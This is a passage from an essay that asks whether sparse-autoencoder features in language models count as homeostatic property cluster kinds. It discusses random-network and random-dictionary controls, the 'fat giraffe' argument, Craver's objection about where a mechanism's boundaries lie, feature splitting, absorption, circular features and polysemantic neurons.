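The control suggests an explanation. Suppose the vectors that enter the network are already sparse mixtures of many directions, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ holds the directions, $z$ holds their strengths, most of them near zero, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any matrix of weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

This is another mixture with the same strengths and new directions $WD$. An SAE could recover the strengths even though nobody had trained $W$. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a small random ReLU network can also make its input look sparser than it was. They leave open which of these effects explains the results for language models.

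A link between trigger and activity can therefore exist in a network that has learned nothing, so a good label is poor evidence of a learned mechanism. But latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect of features that combine information from context. Heap and colleagues claim only that average labelling scores fail to show what SAEs learn from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores did separate trained from random one-layer models. Heap's team also found that small random models scored lower than small trained ones, but the gap was narrower for larger models.

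Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares only one pair of models, SmolLM2-135M and a random copy of it, with a dictionary trained in the same way on each. A measure of how unevenly the dictionary's directions are arranged was higher for the trained model in all ten layers tested, and stayed close to its minimum for the random one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features without an SAE and recovered none of 175 candidates in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 of 175 in a random Mistral 7B.

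Random networks also lack the property that matters most to the cluster account, an output effect that matches the trigger. Their predictions are very poor whether or not anyone alters the activations, so there is no reason to expect a latent that fires on Arabic script to make Arabic output more likely. The data can explain why the latent fires on that script, and perhaps which other latents fire with it, but a matching output effect needs learned weights. This is another reason to prefer tests of output effects to labels when looking for a sustaining mechanism.

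### Random dictionaries on trained networks

The SAE is another possible source of the clustering. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized part of the dictionary instead. One version fixed every direction at its random starting value. Another fixed the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. A third, called "soft-frozen", let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

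These restricted dictionaries came surprisingly close to fully trained ones. The team reports that they scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, on how well labels predict activity. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others. The last result is the most worrying for the cluster account because it involves effects on the output.

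However, the soft-frozen dictionaries were less random than they sound, because each latent could still turn a long way towards a useful direction. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction allows a latent to turn by about 37°, enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was originally perpendicular to it. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Dictionaries with entirely fixed directions did clearly worse than fully trained ones on some tests, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing task, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74.

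*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found a larger advantage for learned latents in matching corresponding items across collections such as libraries of formal mathematics. A random encoder with the same width and a similar average number of active latents could not reproduce the SAE's results. The two encoders were imperfectly matched, since 11% of the random encoder's latents never fired on the sample used to set it up.

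Even so, Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can score well without finding the right features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

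### The fat giraffe

An SAE could also describe a trained network accurately in terms that the network doesn't use. Interpretability researchers call one version of this worry the "fat giraffe" argument. Consider a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for properties such as size, furriness and tail length. Its next thirty layers turn these numbers into a picture, without using the category "giraffe". If someone set the numbers to suit a unicorn, the later layers would draw a unicorn, even if the training data had contained none.

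Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the later layers while the model draws many animals. Describing each picture with the fifty numbers would require up to fifty active latents, but if each animal had its own latent, each picture would require only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary might add one for "fat giraffe". The researcher could conclude that the model packs thousands of animal features into a small space, when it actually computes with fifty variables.

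The example is unfavorable to SAEs because its model does only one task. A language model can do many tasks but does few at once, so its variables may be sparse even if it uses many of them together within a single task. The dictionary is also limited in size, so if it has to cover thousands of tasks, fifty latents for drawing animals may be a better use of space than a thousand for particular animals. These two points make the error less likely but don't rule it out. A division into cases can also be useful even when the network doesn't compute with those cases, as long as it behaves similarly within each one.

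The tests described so far might not expose the mistake. The giraffe latent would fire when the user asked for a giraffe, and amplifying it would move all fifty numbers towards their giraffe values and make the model draw a giraffe, so its trigger and output effect would match very well. A more revealing test would break up the combination, for example by shortening the neck and leaving the other numbers alone. If the later layers drew the short-necked animal without difficulty, they would be treating the variables separately.

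"Giraffe" could still name an HPC kind if that result held. Boyd's account requires something to keep the properties together, and here the early layers do so by producing a long neck, long legs and a patterned coat whenever the request mentions a giraffe. The kind is real, although the mechanism that sustains it lies before the layers in which the researcher found the latent. If the early layers set fatness separately from everything else, however, nothing in the model makes a giraffe more likely to be fat, and the two occur together only when the user asks for both. A large enough dictionary could include one latent for "giraffe" and another for "fat giraffe", but only "giraffe" would satisfy Boyd's second condition.

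## Who decides where the sustaining mechanism begins and ends?

In the giraffe example, the mechanism that keeps the properties together lies in earlier layers than the latent a researcher would find. To describe that mechanism, the researcher would have to decide how far back to go and what to leave out. On Boyd's account, the mechanisms are part of the kind's definition, so if people decide where a mechanism begins and ends, they also seem to be deciding the boundaries of the kind.

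### Craver's objection

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that identifying mechanisms unavoidably involves convention. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, reconstruct the argument with psychiatric examples. Psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if they discover that two kinds of mechanism produce it, and merge major and minor depression if they discover that a single kind produces both. This rule gives an objective classification only if mechanisms can be counted objectively.

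To count two mechanisms as the same type, we have to ignore some of the differences between them. No two livers work in exactly the same way, so if we counted every difference, each liver would be its own kind. Craver argues that we can't just ignore the differences that don't affect how a mechanism behaves, because any difference we can detect has some effect, and whether an effect is too small to matter depends on our interests.

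Applying Boyd's account to the mechanisms themselves doesn't help. If two mechanisms are of the same kind because a single kind of mechanism explains them both, we need to know what makes that a single kind. If they are instead of the same kind because they have the same kinds of parts, we need an account of kinds of parts. Slater (2014) says in *Natural Kindness* that this regress threatens the whole role of mechanisms in Boyd's theory.

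It is also unclear where a mechanism ends. For Craver, something is a part only relative to something the whole does. We can explain a single heartbeat without mentioning the lungs, but we have to mention them to explain how a heart keeps beating for an hour.

Different causes can also lead to the same process, and one cause can lead to different processes. People can catch HIV by sharing syringes or through sex, and both routes lead to the same process in the body. Syphilis can lead to different processes and symptoms. Someone trying to prevent a disease may want to classify cases by how people catch it, while someone treating it may care more about what it is now doing in the body.

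Defenders of Boyd can reply that he never required one mechanism per kind, and that he names several for species. This reply weakens the rule about splitting and merging, but we still have to decide which mechanisms to include.

Part of the objection is less serious for features. On the main reading, all the members of a kind are occasions within one model, so the same weights operate every time. Slater considers a proposal to stop the regress by defining kinds through individual mechanisms, and objects that his liver cells and his wife's would then be different kinds of cell. The main reading already accepts the equivalent result for features, that no kind extends beyond one model. The problem returns if we want to count matching latents in different models as members of one kind, because the models' weights differ. On either reading, we still have to decide which weights to include.

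### How far does the truth circuit extend?

The true-or-false experiment by Ahmad and colleagues can show how the mechanism's boundaries depend on the method used to find them. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the core neuron's activity on a statement with its activity on the paired statement cut the model's preference for the right answer by 53%. Setting the neuron halfway between those two values would remove its information without adding wrong information. If the whole preference changed linearly with the neuron's activity, as the later directions nearly did, the halfway setting would lower it by only 26%.

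Suppose a researcher counts a component as part of the core only if it accounts for at least half of the preference. The neuron would pass with the partner's value and fail with the halfway value. Neither method is wrong. The partner's value measures the harm from misleading information, while the halfway value measures the harm from missing information.

The size of the circuit also depends on what the researcher includes. The core consists of seven neurons across the four models. Sixteen later directions depend on the core's signal and push the same way, and 52 more are counterweights. A further 13 could receive the signal but showed no reliable dependence on it. We might leave out the counterweights when explaining why the model gives the right answer, but we would have to include them to predict the effect of removing the core.

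The circuit also depends on which prompts the researchers compare. Some components may do essential work that is the same for both statements in a pair, such as recognising that the prompt asks for a verdict. If such a component has the same activity on both statements, swapping one value for the other changes nothing, so the experiment leaves the component out of the circuit. If the researchers had compared each prompt with a request for a translation instead, the component could have been in the circuit without any change to the model or its weights.

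### Letting the purpose of the inquiry decide

Boyd can accept much of this, since he already held that a category's usefulness depends on the inquiry. Onishi and Serpico point out that his 1999 paper allows kinds to be somewhat relative to interests. It also allows the properties of some HPC kinds to stay together without a homeostatic mechanism, although most of his followers treat mechanisms as the distinctive part of the theory.

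This response needn't make kinds arbitrary. We choose the purpose, but whether a classification serves it depends on the world. A researcher making a claim about a feature would have to state the purpose, such as monitoring prompts for false statements, and then show that the circuit drawn for it supports reliable predictions. This is easier than showing that only one circuit is correct. But the researcher has to choose the purpose before drawing the circuit, or they could defend almost any boundary afterwards.

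Slater thinks this response allows so much convention in identifying mechanisms that it may be incompatible with the accommodation thesis, which requires our categories to fit the world's causal structure. If the structure that categories have to fit comes partly from our own choices, the requirement is weaker than it first appeared.

Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon raise a different objection, that HPC theory leaves out some kinds that scientists use and admits others that scientists reject. Slater discusses a case that helps explain the first half of this objection. Natural selection can gradually split a species by favouring the extremes of a trait, yet ecologists studying the species over a few decades can still make reliable predictions about it.

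The objection that Boyd's account excludes some kinds scientists recognize and admits others they reject may also apply to networks. A strict version of the account might exclude latents that help with copying, because the words they promote change from one occasion to the next. It might admit some of the persistent carriers found by Stecher and colleagues that respond to broken characters, which many researchers would dismiss as artifacts of text encoding. But the objection depends on having a successful scientific classification to compare with the theory, and interpretability researchers don't yet have one for features.

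Serpico and Guala (2025) write in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* that Reydon and Ereshefsky now regard kinds as representations that are grounded in reality but designed to serve various goals, including practical ones. A latent that works well in a safety monitor could meet this standard even if nobody knew its circuit. Showing that it does would be fairly easy, but would tell us less than knowing the circuit about why the latent works or when it might stop working.

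### Stable clusters without mechanisms

Slater proposes dropping the mechanism from the definition. He argues that a mechanism isn't enough to make a cluster stable. A thermostat in a guest room is a homeostatic mechanism, but it won't keep the room warm if faulty wiring keeps cutting its power. We could build a robot to switch it back on, but then we would need to know how reliable the robot was.

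Slater also argues that a mechanism isn't always necessary. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical but don't interbreed, so interbreeding can't explain why they remain alike. They share an ancestor, but Slater denies that this amounts to homeostasis. Some inherited traits may persist because nothing has disturbed them. Similarly, the weights of a finished model stay the same because nobody is training it, not because anything corrects them. But unlike shared ancestry, the weights produce the feature's properties anew each time.

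What matters for prediction, on Slater's view, is *cliquish stability*. If three members of a group of friends are at the mall, the other two are probably there as well. To define this more exactly, let $\phi$ be a cluster of properties and let each $\phi_i$ be a sub-cluster, containing some of those properties but not all. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for many of its sub-clusters,

$$p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \big([\phi_i]x \Rightarrow [\phi]x\big)$$

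In words, if $p$ had been the case, anything with the sub-cluster would still probably have had the cluster as a whole, though not necessarily every property in it. This must remain true as we add further suppositions one after another. The suppositions must be consistent with the laws of nature and with the links between the properties, and they must be relevant to the inquiry. For example, a doctor can rely on a generalisation about which blood types occur in a population, even if a different migration thousands of years ago would have made it false, because nothing the doctor could do for a patient depends on that possibility.

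For a feature, the relevant suppositions might be that the text had been longer, informal or about another subject. Someone monitoring a finished model could ignore the supposition that its training data had been different. The feature wouldn't have to stay active from one token to the next, because Slater requires the properties to occur together, not to last. Researchers could therefore test his condition without tracing a circuit, by varying the text and checking whether some of the feature's properties still predict the rest.

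Showing that a kind's properties are stable is much easier than identifying the mechanism that sustains them, but Onishi and Serpico argue that stability alone can't explain some of the inferences we make about kinds. Biologists discovered tiny gears on a young planthopper's hind legs that synchronise the legs when it jumps. It was reasonable to expect the same gears in other young planthoppers, because such a complex structure is unlikely to be an accident. If we knew only that the insects' familiar properties were stable, we would have no reason to expect the insects to share a new one.

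The same difficulty could arise in a network. Suppose a researcher amplifies a latent for legal citations and finds that the model also starts writing in the past tense. We can't infer from the stability of the latent's known properties whether this will happen in other contexts. We would have reason to expect it if we found that the latent's direction feeds a component that promotes past-tense verbs. Slater agrees that finding mechanisms can help scientists discover stable clusters, but he denies that mechanisms belong in the definition of a kind.

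Onishi and Serpico also think that Slater's account has trouble with properties that change with conditions. Gold has different properties at different temperatures, and we have to understand how these properties are related before we can see them as states of the same substance. Similarly, a feature that adds the same amount to the logits of Arabic tokens in every context can make Arabic very likely in one context and leave it improbable in another. These look like different effects if we measure only the probabilities, but we can see from the weights that they come from the same change to the logits.

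### Features as nodes in a causal network

In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi keeps the homeostatic account's appeal to causes but doesn't require the causes to form a mechanism. He proposes that kinds are nodes in causal networks, meaning properties or groups of properties systematically connected to many others as causes and effects. The connections can be functional, and the properties need not be in equilibrium, since independent causes may produce them repeatedly. He thinks human interests only select which parts of the causal structure we study and don't usually alter it. He also thinks artificial things, including AI systems, can belong to kinds as real as those in nature.

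To count as a kind on this account, a feature would need many causal connections but would not need a homeostatic process. This is easier to test, because researchers can intervene on the feature and record what changes. The core neurons in the truth experiment do well by this standard because an average of 17 later directions per model depended reliably on them. Khalidi also argues that a psychological category can be valid without matching a single brain structure. By the same reasoning, a feature spread over several layers could still be one node.

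Onishi and Serpico object that the same causal process can often be drawn in several ways. Suppose a property $Q_1$ produces an effect $P$ when either $Q_2$ or $Q_3$ is also present. We can draw one node for the whole combination $Q_1 \wedge (Q_2 \vee Q_3)$, two nodes for $Q_1 \wedge Q_2$ and $Q_1 \wedge Q_3$, or a node for $Q_1$ alone with the others as background conditions. These diagrams contain the same information but different numbers of nodes and connections, so they seem to give different numbers of kinds.

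Restricting kinds to the "core" properties from which others derive doesn't settle where the sustaining mechanism begins and ends. Thorium-234 forms when uranium-238 decays, so all of its properties derive from an earlier process, but it would be strange to conclude that thorium isn't a kind.

We could draw the latents that respond to Arabic script as a single node that is active whenever any of them fires, or as one node each. The dictionary may have split the script in a way that the network doesn't, but we can't tell from the diagram alone. We also have to choose a threshold for drawing connections, and if it is low enough, even a random direction could look highly connected.

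Researchers have to make choices about a mechanism's boundaries even when they use software. Onishi and Serpico discuss algorithms that find large-scale causal structure in detailed data, and note that researchers must still choose among algorithms and settings. They suspect that any account of kinds based on causal processes will depend partly on human interests.

### Features as courses of development

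Serpico and Guala look for sharper boundaries in how systems change. They use the term *homeorhesis* ("similar flow") to describe a system that tends to keep to a course of development rather than a fixed state. They borrow Conrad Waddington's picture of a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. Small disturbances may push a system up the side of its valley, but it tends to roll back. A new kind begins where a valley forks, and its members are the systems that follow the same branch.

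Two systems that have just taken different branches may look more alike than two systems at opposite ends of the same branch, so comparing their current properties would group them wrongly. Cancer is one of Serpico and Guala's main examples. The event that started a tumour may no longer be what sustains it, because later changes in the cells keep them on the same course. To classify the cells, researchers need to know what the cells are likely to become as well as what they are like now.

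Applied to training, the account would treat a feature as a path that the network's development tends to follow. This fits the finding by Stecher and colleagues that the firing patterns of persistent carriers settled early while their directions kept changing, but their evidence is correlational. In a better test, researchers would disturb the weights soon after the carriers appear, continue training, and check whether the same features return. They would also have to identify the point at which a network becomes committed to one feature instead of another. This would be harder than showing that a cluster is stable in a finished model, because they would have to run at least part of the training many times.

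It would also answer a different question, because someone monitoring a finished model wants to know what a feature will do on the next occasion, after its development is over. The account could apply more directly to text generation, where each new token becomes part of the next input. Researchers could insert a few English words into a passage a model is writing in Arabic and see whether the text returns to Arabic. If it did, the passage would be keeping to a course in something like the required sense. The members of the kind would then be whole passages rather than single occasions.

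Our interests still have a role in this account. Serpico and Guala say that we choose which variables to measure and how similar two courses must be to count as the same. Cells pass through forks at every moment, but medical researchers study only the forks that matter for disease.

### Boundaries that survive a change of method

Slater thinks we can reasonably treat a kind as fixed and objective if it stays largely the same when people classify things differently. We can apply the same idea to a circuit by changing the method used to find it and seeing which parts remain.

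Some choices in the truth experiment matter less than others. If every component responds linearly, the halfway setting halves all the measured effects. A fixed threshold will then exclude some components it previously included, but the ranking of the components will stay the same. A rule such as "keep every component with at least a tenth of the largest effect" will select the same circuit at either setting.

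The choice of comparison can change how components rank, because it can reduce a component's measured effect to zero. So a researcher who claims that a neuron is central to how a model represents truth should test it with several kinds of comparison. Without such tests, the evidence from Ahmad and colleagues supports the narrower claim that these neurons help the model distinguish a true statement from its false counterpart.

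## Which partial, mixed and borderline cases does the view allow?

Even when researchers agree on which weights belong to a feature's circuit, on many occasions only some of the feature's properties are present. Boyd's idea of imperfect homeostasis allows for this to some extent. People also call a feature "partly" present when its activation is merely weak, but weak activation is different from lacking some of the properties.

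### Three meanings of partial membership

An occasion can lack some of the properties in the cluster. Suppose an English article quotes a short Arabic phrase and then returns to English. At the last Arabic token, the trigger is present and the Arabic-script direction is active, but the rest of the network pushes the prediction so strongly toward English that it hardly changes. This occasion lacks only a noticeable effect on the output, so it still belongs to the kind, just as a white tiger is still a tiger.

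An occasion can also involve only part of the mechanism, much as an infertile tiger does. A finished model's weights are fixed, but they don't all play their usual role every time. When a researcher adds the Arabic direction to the activations on a list of numbers, the later weights read it as usual, but the earlier weights that normally write it contribute nothing. If a researcher instead removes the direction from the activations on real Arabic text, the earlier weights still write it, but it is gone before the later weights can read it.

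Weak activation isn't on Boyd's list. A latent's activation strength varies among members, as weight does among tigers, and a 100 kg tiger isn't half as much of a tiger as a 200 kg one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) treats strength as intensity, so that scaling a feature's vector makes the same meaning more or less intense, and only a change of angle changes the meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) treats strength as evidence that a concept is present. Neither reading makes a weak activation a partial member, just as glimpsing a striped animal in fog gives weak evidence of a tiger without making the animal partly a tiger.

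### Weak activations that don't fit the label

Only a quarter of the tokens that most weakly activated the Arabic-script latent were in Arabic script. Interference from other features in superposition is one possible reason the other tokens activated it.

Sometimes another feature's circuit produces a little activity along the Arabic direction without an Arabic trigger. This activity has little effect on the output. Suppose an activation of 5 adds 3 to the logits of Arabic tokens, which multiplies their odds by about 20. In a one-layer model the effect is roughly proportional, so an activation of 0.5 adds 0.3 and multiplies the odds by only about 1.35. Such an occasion isn't a member of the kind, because it shows so little of the property family and has the wrong cause.

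A token of real Arabic text might have the same activation of 0.5. This occasion is a member because the usual trigger produced the activity through the usual weights. A threshold on activation therefore can't decide membership, and a researcher has to look at the text and at what else is active to tell the two occasions apart.

Some cases will remain indeterminate. An Arabic word spelled in Latin letters might activate the direction weakly and make Arabic script slightly more likely. On Boyd's account, there may be no fact about whether this occasion belongs to the kind, and we describe it best by listing which of the cluster's properties it has.

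### A broad latent that splits

Where a small dictionary has one broad latent, a larger dictionary often has several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues called this *feature splitting*. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) suggests that splitting reflects the structure of the data. Brill represents possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and connects two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right output for both. Connected points form clusters, and a network can generalise within each cluster.

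Brill assumes that these clusters are random, which lets him use percolation theory, the mathematics of how random connections join up. Near a critical density of connected points, and in six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size $s$ follows

$$n_s \propto s^{-5/2}$$

In Brill's model, a cluster four times as large is 32 times rarer. Large clusters contain smaller ones, which may contain still smaller ones, down to the finest detail in the data. A small dictionary has room only for the main clusters, and a larger one can add their parts. Brill claims only that the model agrees qualitatively with experiments. He adds that connections of varying strength might better describe concepts based on family resemblance, which have more and less typical members.

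Boyd allows one kind to fall within another, as tigers fall within cats. But a narrower latent needs its own justification. Suppose a latent for legal text splits into one for contracts and one for court rulings. If the model has weights that connect contracts with words such as "hereinafter" and rulings with words such as "appellant", both narrower categories can be kinds within the broader one. A larger dictionary might also have a latent for contracts that mention Ohio. If the model treats these contracts exactly as we would expect from "contract" and "Ohio" separately, the latent does not pick out a further kind, because nothing in the model holds its properties together.

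Splitting therefore isn't evidence against the broad feature, unless the properties shared by all legal text have no common cause. This would be true even if splitting stopped or reversed in very large dictionaries.

### A general latent that fails to fire

David Chanin and colleagues identified a related problem in 2024 and called it *absorption*. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates it with India and Asia. Every passage about India is also about Asia, so an "Asia" latent should fire on all of them. Instead, the autoencoder may learn one latent for India and another for Asia except India.

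The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 that stands for Asia, and $r$ a perpendicular direction of length 1 for whatever distinguishes India from the rest of Asia. Suppose that a passage about India produces the activations $v + \alpha r$. The dictionary could rebuild them from two latents, $v$ and $r$, or from a single latent that points along $v + \alpha r$. Both ways are exact, but under the standard penalty they have different costs:

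$$\lambda(1+\alpha) \;\text{ for two latents}, \qquad \lambda\sqrt{1+\alpha^2} \;\text{ for one}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the two latents and about $1.41\lambda$ for the single one. Training therefore favours a combined India latent and an Asia latent that does not activate whenever India comes up.

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption using the first letters of words. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a word's first letter from the model's activations. They then looked for words on which the main latents for a letter failed to detect it but the probe succeeded, and used ablation to check whether another latent had taken over. SAEBench, a later set of tests for sparse autoencoders, drops the ablation and measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction.

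An occasion can still belong to the general kind when the general latent is inactive. The activations $v + \alpha r$ contain the whole Asia direction, and the probe can detect it, so the gap is in the dictionary rather than the model. But a successful probe shows only that the information is available. If removing $v$ from passages about India didn't affect what the model predicts about Asia, the model would be processing India separately, and these occasions would lack the output effect as well as the latent's activity.

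The main remedy changes how the autoencoder learns. A *Matryoshka* SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations without help from the others, so its latents have to be general. *HiPACE* (2026) works out what happens next, under a penalty that charges $\lambda$ for each active latent. Once the general latent is firing, adding the specific one costs $\lambda$ and removes a squared error of $\alpha^2$, so the specific latent fires only if

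$$\lambda < \alpha^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is 0.25. Above it, the dictionary represents a passage about India only as a passage about Asia. The argument also assumes that the smallest dictionary lines up with the general concept.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in tests on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other designs, though separate training runs can still produce different latents. *C²R* (2026) objects that the nesting makes reconstruction less accurate, and proposes a penalty on redundant activity instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that earlier hierarchical designs don't show which general latent goes with which specific one, so a researcher who finds the Asia latent inactive doesn't know which specific latents to check.

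Absorption can also be gradual. Grandien and colleagues describe a soft form, in which the general latent stays on but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. They detect it by checking, on inputs where at least one specific latent is active, whether the general latent's strength rises or falls with that of the strongest specific one. In SAEs trained on images, both forms of absorption damaged the hierarchies. Soft absorption makes a general latent's strength a poor guide to how clearly the concept is present, but the occasions on which the latent is weakened still belong to the kind.

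### Features with more than one dimension

The features discussed so far each have a single direction, but some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. Mistral 7B has similar circles.

A circle needs two dimensions, but so do any two ordinary features side by side. To tell these apart, Engels and colleagues ask whether we can rotate and shift the feature's values so that they divide into two simpler parts, $a$ and $b$. There are two ways for this to work:

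- **The parts are independent.** The latitude and longitude of a place may be like this, if knowing one says nothing about the other.
- **The parts are never active together.** Breeds of dog may be like this, if each breed has its own direction.

If neither works, the feature is *irreducible*. Real data rarely fit either description exactly, so the team also measures how close a feature comes. For independence, the measure is the smallest mutual information between the parts under any rotation:

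$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

Independent parts would score zero, but the days of the week scored 0.95 bits in one plane of GPT-2's activations. The second possibility is a part that is usually off, which would leave many values near zero. The test for this is to find the line through the plane with the most points very close to it. The best line captured 48% of the points. By both measures, the days looked less divisible than typical groups of latents. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also suggest that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

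A sparse autoencoder can only use straight directions, so it represents a circle in pieces. Two latents could span the plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every day. The sparsity penalty favours many latents pointing to different parts of the circle, with only a few active at once. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes three possible results for curved shapes. Each point may get its own latent, a few latents may serve as coordinates for the whole shape, or a moderate number may cover overlapping regions. Goodfire found the overlapping pattern in real models. On a curve that represents temperature, for example, one latent fired at the cold end and another at the hot end.

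Boyd's account allows curved features, such as a circle representing the days of the week, because it doesn't require a kind's members to share one direction. The members of the day-of-the-week kind are the occasions on which the model represents a day. Their positions on the circle differ, but the relation between the day in the text, the position and the effect on the output stays constant. They form a single kind if the same weights handle every position, for instance by moving two steps around the circle to find the day after tomorrow. A latent for Monday might also pick out a narrower kind, as in feature splitting.

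Continuity between days would be further evidence for a single kind. Anthropic suggests checking whether a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues report that the circles represent time as continuous.

However, the test for irreducibility doesn't decide whether something is a homeostatic cluster. Latitude and longitude may be independent, but a place that has one always has the other. If one circuit computes both whenever the text names a place, they could belong to a single kind, just as a tiger's size and stripe pattern can vary independently within one species.

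### Kinds whose members look very different

Positions on a circle form a smooth series, but members of some species take sharply different forms. Biologists call this *polymorphism*. Only male mallards have green heads. Peppered moths begin life as caterpillars that look like twigs. In some ant species, soldiers can be nearly 200 times the size of workers.

Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen object in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* that a theory of shared properties can't explain differences within a species such as those between male and female ducks. Both forms are normal, unlike a white tiger, which departs from the usual pattern. Natural selection can maintain differences as well as similarities. They recommend studying how traits are distributed across a whole population and treating uniformity as one possible distribution.

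Boyd answers by putting conditional properties in the cluster. Every mallard, male or female, has the property "green head if male", so mallards are alike in that respect. Ereshefsky and Matthen reply that conditional properties could unite any group of things. We could unite bees and apes by saying that they all have antennae if they have one set of genes and hair if they have another. Boyd's defenders could insist on a single mechanism behind the conditional property, which would rule out grouping bees with apes. But male and female mammals have different chromosomes and develop differently, so Ereshefsky and Matthen think this restriction would also rule out grouping male mammals with female ones.

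Magnus (2011), in *Drakes, seadevils, and similarity fetishism*, also rejects Boyd's answer, because he doubts that "if she were male, she would have a green head" describes anything about a particular female mallard. It might mean only that male mallards have green heads, but then it would be equally true that his telephone would have a green head if it were a male mallard. If we hold her species fixed while imagining the change, we already need to know what makes something a mallard. If we imagine a treatment that changes her sex, the result depends on the treatment, and perhaps no ornithologist knows what it would be.

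Magnus's own solution is to stop requiring the members of a kind to be similar. We find clusters of properties, look for the mechanisms behind them, and let the extent of those mechanisms determine what belongs to the kind. The males and females of a species form two overlapping clusters, but one process of reproduction produces both, and neither could continue without the other. Magnus calls the result a complex of related clusters.

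Magnus counts even certain deep-sea anglerfish species as kinds, although the male is tiny, fuses with the female and lives on her blood, so a single specimen tells us little about the species as a whole. His reason is that the species explains why there continue to be such fish. Martínez's measure of co-occurrence, in *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters*, is another way to connect the different forms of a species, since learning that a mallard is male makes it more likely that it has a green head.

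### One concept in several languages

Suppose a model that accepts text and images has a latent for bridges. It fires on bridges in English text, French text and photographs, and it promotes "bridge" when the model is writing in English and "pont" when in French. The feature is polymorphic because both its triggers and its effects vary between occasions.

Boyd's conditional properties work better here than they do for mallards because researchers can test them. They can translate the English passage into French, run the model again and see whether the latent promotes "pont". The test is less clear for a photograph, which has no single translation into text. But the problem of bees and apes remains, because we could just as easily say that a neuron that responds to Korean and HTTP requests promotes Korean words if the text is Korean and web headers if it isn't.

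To exclude that neuron we need a common mechanism, as Magnus proposes, but we can't use the one he relies on. In his account, shared history unites the members of a species and interbreeding sets its boundaries. All the features of a model come from the same training run, so by that standard every occasion in the model would belong to one kind. Features also have no obvious equivalent of a breeding barrier to divide that kind into smaller ones.

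The circuit is a better candidate. English, French and images enter the model by different routes, much as males and females develop differently. If these routes lead to the same activity in the middle of the network, and the same later weights process it, the three kinds of input share enough of a mechanism to form one kind. The study of grammatical concepts described earlier gives some support for this in text, because removing multilingual latents reduced a classifier to near chance in many languages. A more direct test would be to copy the bridge activity from a French passage into an English one and check whether the model then writes about bridges in English.

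Researchers might instead find that each language has its own route from trigger to output, and that the dictionary merged these routes because they often carry the same information. The single label would then cover two or more kinds. Biologists likewise count the look-alike fruit flies in Slater's example as two species.

### A neuron that responds to unrelated things

Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The occasions when it is active belong to several kinds whose circuits share the neuron, so it doesn't correspond to any single kind. Brill suggests that this sharing occurs because an input usually belongs to only one cluster, so features for different clusters are rarely active together and a network can store them in overlapping neurons with little interference.

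The four triggers share a mechanism, the neuron and its output weights, but that isn't enough to make them one kind. The neuron sends the same signal whichever trigger activates it, so later layers need signals from other neurons to continue Korean text in Korean and a web request with more of the request. The neuron helps to carry each link between trigger and effect, but it doesn't connect Korean with HTTP, so we can infer little about what it does on web requests from what we learn about it on Korean text. Sharing a cause isn't enough for membership in biology either. Magnus notes that duck droppings are a product of the species' history, but they aren't mallards.

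Another sort of polysemantic neuron does correspond to a single kind. Bricken and colleagues give an example to show that superposition isn't the only cause of polysemanticity. In it, a network has only one neuron to distinguish four features. If the neuron fires for two of them, the network splits its prediction between the same two next tokens whichever of the two features is present. Both features act through the same weights and have the same effect, so for this network they form one kind with an unusual trigger, although a person would call it a mixture.

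### Could any result count against the view?

The view allows so many exceptions that a defender could explain away almost any failure, and we can't learn anything about features from a view that fits every result. For example, a defender could attribute a missing effect to imperfect homeostasis, a silent latent to absorption, and an unexpected effect to a conditional property.

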